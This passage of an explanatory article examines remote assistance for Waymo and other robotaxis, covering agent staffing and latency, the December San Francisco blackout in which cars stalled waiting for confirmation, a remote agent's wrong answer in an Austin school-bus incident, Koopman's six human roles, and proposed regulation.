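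Waymo's figures of 70 agents and 3,000 cars work out to one agent for every 43 cars, compared with one supervisor for every ten drones at Flytrex. The ratio on the road is lower, because some cars are always parked or charging. Each agent can cover this many cars because agents answer calls instead of following vehicles. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work about 11,800 hours a week, enough to give each ride at most 1.8 minutes of help on average. The true figure must be lower, since agents are sometimes idle, but nobody outside the company can tell by how much. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* reports that Waymo and six other companies all refused to disclose how often their agents step in.

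Waymo has told Congress that its median one-way latency, the time a signal takes to travel, is 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. The round trip to the Philippines takes half a second, which hardly matters when a car is waiting at a junction. Most of the other companies that gave average figures to Markey's office reported similar latencies, although May Mobility's worst case was 500 milliseconds. Tesla gave no latency figures, but it needs a fast link more because its remote staff may drive a car themselves at up to 10 miles (16 kilometres) an hour.

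The time a car spends waiting for a free agent matters more. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) says only that cars usually reach an agent promptly, but on the evening of the blackout they did not.

### The evening of 20 December

The power cut began with a fire at a substation owned by the utility PG&E and spread to nearly a third of the city. Waymo's filing in response to the regulator's questions gives the most detailed timeline.

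| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About noon | The first traffic signals go dark, and Waymo's cars cross the junctions without notable trouble |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts returning cars to the depot because its own buildings have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise far above their usual level, and agents take longer to answer |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends the service and hurries to park its cars or recall them |
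| The next day | The service resumes, except in the few areas still without power |

Waymo's product director, Chinmay Jain, attributed the trouble to the scale of the blackout and how cautiously the software handles fully dark traffic signals, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Nightfall may also have contributed, since the sun set just before 5 p.m.

Cars waiting for an answer stood still at the junctions. One resident said that five of them crowded the crossing outside his flat and that his own driver had to swerve between them to pick him up (Fortune, 2025). Some robotaxis also blocked others. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that clearing such a jam may mean letting particular cars go first. An agent who answers requests in the order they arrive could tell a car to proceed while another stopped robotaxi is in its way.

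Waymo's filing shows that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, both treat this count of stops as the number of stalled robotaxis, which they give as more than 1,500. Some of the stops had ordinary causes such as congestion. In more than 96 per cent of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Waymo told KQED that its roadside staff or tow trucks made 62 retrievals and that police, fire or ambulance crews had to move two cars.

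These figures don't show how badly the cars blocked the streets, because a stop of two minutes counts the same as one of forty. The SFCTA reports that Waymo's representatives declined to say at a city hearing on 2 March 2026 how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic. According to the city, at least three Waymo cars hindered the emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

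Firefighters can call Waymo and ask a remote operator to move a car, and during the blackout these calls formed a second queue. According to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, city dispatchers called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

Waymo did not start the traffic jam. Police were already directing cars by hand at some junctions, and the city's metro and light-rail systems also had to cut services. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie said the company responded well after the city told it about the problems, but should have been more proactive. A human taxi driver in the same jam could at least have reversed out of the way when a fire engine sounded its siren.

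### Three hundred calls at once

A simple calculation shows how a well-staffed centre can fall so far behind. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from Waymo. Suppose 300 cars ask for help at the same moment, each call takes two minutes, and 20 agents share the work:

300 calls × 2 minutes / 20 agents = 30 minutes

The first 20 cars get an agent immediately, the last 20 wait 28 minutes, and the average wait is 14 minutes. If the same 300 calls were spread evenly over a day, one would come every 4.8 minutes. A single agent could answer them all without making any car wait, and a team of 20 would be busy 2 per cent of the time.

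The calls in a blackout all have the same cause, unlike those in the earlier queue for a supervisor of several aircraft. Sharing the blackout calls among a team helps much less than usual, because no colleague is free to take them.

The surge also persists, because soon after a car gets its answer, it reaches another dark signal. Suppose each car drives for five minutes before it has to ask again. If 20 agents finish ten calls a minute in total, each of 300 cars gets a turn only every half an hour. It spends five of those minutes driving, two on the call and 23 waiting. The queue will not clear as long as all the cars stay in the area. The 20 agents could serve at most 70 such cars without a wait.

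A company can respond by withdrawing cars, hiring agents or having its cars ask fewer questions. If cars asked at only one dark signal in five, they would drive for 25 minutes between questions, and the wait for an answer would fall from 23 minutes to three. Achieving the same wait by hiring would require 60 agents instead of 20, and most of them would have nothing to do on an ordinary day.

### What Waymo changed

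Waymo's main response has been to reduce the number of confirmation requests its cars send. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published a few days after the blackout, explains that these checks dated from the company's early deployment, when it chose to be especially cautious, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. Waymo can now tell its cars when an area is blacked out, so they can cross dark junctions there with fewer requests. It has also set up an internal alert for a sudden rise in requests. The company took 55 minutes to suspend its service after the surge began, so an earlier warning could make a large difference.

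When cars request confirmation less often, people have fewer chances to catch mistakes in how the software interprets a junction. Koopman warns that pressure to reduce requests works against safety, because a car that fails to request help may do something dangerous. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday without incident, KQED reports. This is encouraging, but an agent had confirmed some of those crossings beforehand, so they are weaker evidence about cars crossing without help.

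Koopman also wants companies to be able to add agents quickly during a power cut or an earthquake. The more readily cars ask for help, the larger this reserve has to be. Waymo told the hearing that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but could not say how many people it had added. Jain said the company already adjusted the number of agents to demand, and that their location "had no implications" for what happened. He is probably right about location, since a tenth of a second's delay from distance is trivial beside a wait of several minutes, but the number of agents could have affected that wait.

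From 1 July 2026, a California law known as AB 1777 requires robotaxi companies to let first responders reach a human operator through a hotline within 30 seconds. The dispatcher on hold had waited more than 50 minutes. City departments also asked Waymo to connect its software to their notices telling people to avoid an area, so that its cars would stay away from emergencies. Waymo would not commit to this at the hearing.

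Later disruptions had different causes. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) reported that about a dozen Waymo cars became stuck among crowds and closed roads after the fireworks on 4 July 2026, some for so long that their batteries ran out. In November, Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reported that the company had paused service during heavy rain because cars were stopping in flooded streets. A map of blacked-out areas would not have helped in either case. The driving software may have been more at fault than remote assistance, but in events of this kind many cars need help at once.

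### A school bus and a traffic light

A quick answer can also be wrong. The best-documented case happened in Austin, Texas, at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

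Three other vehicles then drove past the bus. The Waymo car's software sent an agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another vehicle passed, the agent answered "No", and the robotaxi drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. A sixth vehicle followed it, and nobody was hurt.

The car had correctly stopped, and it moved off only after a remote agent advised it wrongly. The NTSB has not yet explained the agent's mistake. Markey's office asks whether the agent lacked an American driving licence or saw an outdated picture, but neither seems likely. The agent was in Novi, Michigan, and Waymo requires every agent to hold a licence. The stop arms were still out when the car moved off, so a short delay in the video would not have hidden them.

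The question's wording may have been a problem because it combines two questions. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off, and the agent could not answer them separately. A wrong "no" could also have killed a child, whereas a wrong "yes" would have delayed an empty car for perhaps a minute. A safer design could require a second check before a car passes anything it has stopped for as a possible school bus.

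The human drivers of the other five vehicles made the same mistake as the agent, but the incident was one of several. Waymo had already recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to update their software after similar cases in Austin, and the NTSB later began investigating another, from 25 March 2026, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

Latency did contribute to the other wrong answer. Axios describes a Waymo agent who told a car to turn left because the light looked yellow in the video, when it had already turned red. Koopman describes what may be the same case, although in his version the agent said the light was green. The car entered the junction in San Francisco and collided or nearly collided with a vehicle that had right of way, but no one was seriously injured.

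The robotics researcher Missy Cummings argues that having agents closer than the Philippines would help. On Waymo's current figures, this would shorten the round trip by about a fifth of a second. An agent might need two seconds to look at the picture and choose an answer, so a light could easily change even if the agent sat across the street. It would be more effective for answers about traffic lights to expire after a moment, or for cars never to ask a remote person about a signal that can change before the reply arrives.

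Waymo says its software can reject an agent's suggestions. Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, told Markey that its vehicle would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality", even if the agent's picture was out of date. This safeguard is useful when an agent proposes driving into a wall that the sensors can detect. It is weakest when the software cannot identify what the sensors have detected, which is also when it requests help. In both cases described above, the car followed the wrong answer.

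A regulator cannot tell from two cases how often agents are wrong. That would require the number of requests, which the companies will not disclose.

### Six roles instead of two

The companies insist their agents are assistants, not drivers, and that the software stays responsible for safety. Koopman, in *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, considers this the wrong distinction. He sorts the work into six roles, each of which a person can do either on site or remotely.

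| Role | What the person does | Robotaxi example |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Controls at least one part of the vehicle's movement continuously | Steering it over a data link |
| Supervisor | Watches, notices danger and steps in without being asked | Watching the video with an emergency stop button |
| Decider | Answers a specific question or approves a plan | Saying whether a stopped vehicle is a school bus |
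| Responder | Works out what to do about a problem the automation cannot handle | Dealing with the police after a crash |
| Standby | Stays ready to take one of the other roles | Waiting in a call centre for the next request |
| Maintainer | Diagnoses faults and keeps the vehicle fit to run | Deciding whether a warning light should end a trip |

A supervisor in his sense has a narrower job than the remote supervisors described so far, who may be waiting for a call. The important difference from a decider is that a supervisor has to notice the problem and has failed at the job if he or she misses a danger, whereas a decider can rely on the car to send a request. A decider becomes a responder when the question changes from "is that light red?" to "what do I do now?"

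An incident manager would be a responder, spending long periods on standby and occasionally making decisions. Waymo also employs people titled Incident Manager, but they coordinate the whole company's response to a crisis. They are on duty day and night, and more than 100 specialists are on call to help them.

Koopman's main argument is that a remote agent whose answer changes what the car does has affected safety and owes the public reasonable care. The company would have no reason to ask if the answer changed nothing. He therefore rejects a statement by AVSC, the industry group, that remote assistance cannot perform safety-critical functions such as driving. He points out that recognising the colour of a traffic light is part of driving, even if the agent doesn't steer.

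*Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (2026) keeps the more usual distinction between remote assistance and remote driving, which depends partly on who moves the vehicle. An operator who steers along a path the car suggests is therefore still driving. An operator with a steering wheel on the desk is not necessarily a remote driver, because the distinction does not depend on the design of the workplace.

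By this definition the agent in Michigan was plainly an assistant. An engineer can use that classification to decide which controls the workstation needs, but it doesn't settle for a court who was at fault. Koopman's scheme suits that question better because it attaches a duty to each role. He does not want agents made scapegoats, since a badly designed job can make mistakes inevitable. He thinks companies should settle among themselves who pays, and that an injured person should not have to prove whether the fault lay with the software or the agent.

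### Who should set the rules

Besides latency, Cummings criticises borrowed controls, such as the ordinary video-game controllers that some operators of automated shuttle buses use. These can leave a person unsure which mode the vehicle is in, and she says such confusion contributed to a recent crash in Orlando. She also objects that the United States has no regulations on how remote operators must qualify. Waymo's agents in the Philippines need a local driving licence, and the company retrains them every six months.

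Markey's office wants agents to hold at least an American driving licence. The Austin case shows that this would not be enough, but it is still reasonable to ask people who interpret American road signs to know the American rules. Waymo defends its hiring by citing background checks, drug tests, a review of each agent's driving history, and tests of colour vision and spatial recognition. None of these would show whether an agent can read a confusing scene quickly during a surge.

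The blackout gave Cummings another reason to call for federal rules. NDTV's *Are Driverless Taxis Really The Future?* (2025) quotes her as saying that regulators should require back-up remote operations for catastrophic failures. Koopman told the same outlet that regulators should demand proof that a company can handle an earthquake, which could knock out traffic signals, roads and mobile networks at once. Remote agents could then be unable to reach many of the cars, however many agents were on duty.

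Waymo answers its critics partly by citing its safety record. According to KQED, the company says its cars have 88 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death in San Francisco than human drivers do. If that is right, it is a strong argument for keeping the cars on the road. But the figure counts crashes, so it would not include a patient harmed because a stationary robotaxi held up an ambulance. Waymo told the state regulator that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that needed new rules.

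California's Department of Motor Vehicles said after the blackout that it was drafting standards for remote drivers. MITRE (2025), an American non-profit research organisation, had already proposed a stricter default, treating remote assistance as safety-critical until there is enough evidence that it adds no risk. This puts the burden of proof on the operator, as European aviation rules do for flights with fewer pilots. A robotaxi company could meet that burden only by releasing figures on how often its cars ask for help, how long they wait and how often the answer is wrong.
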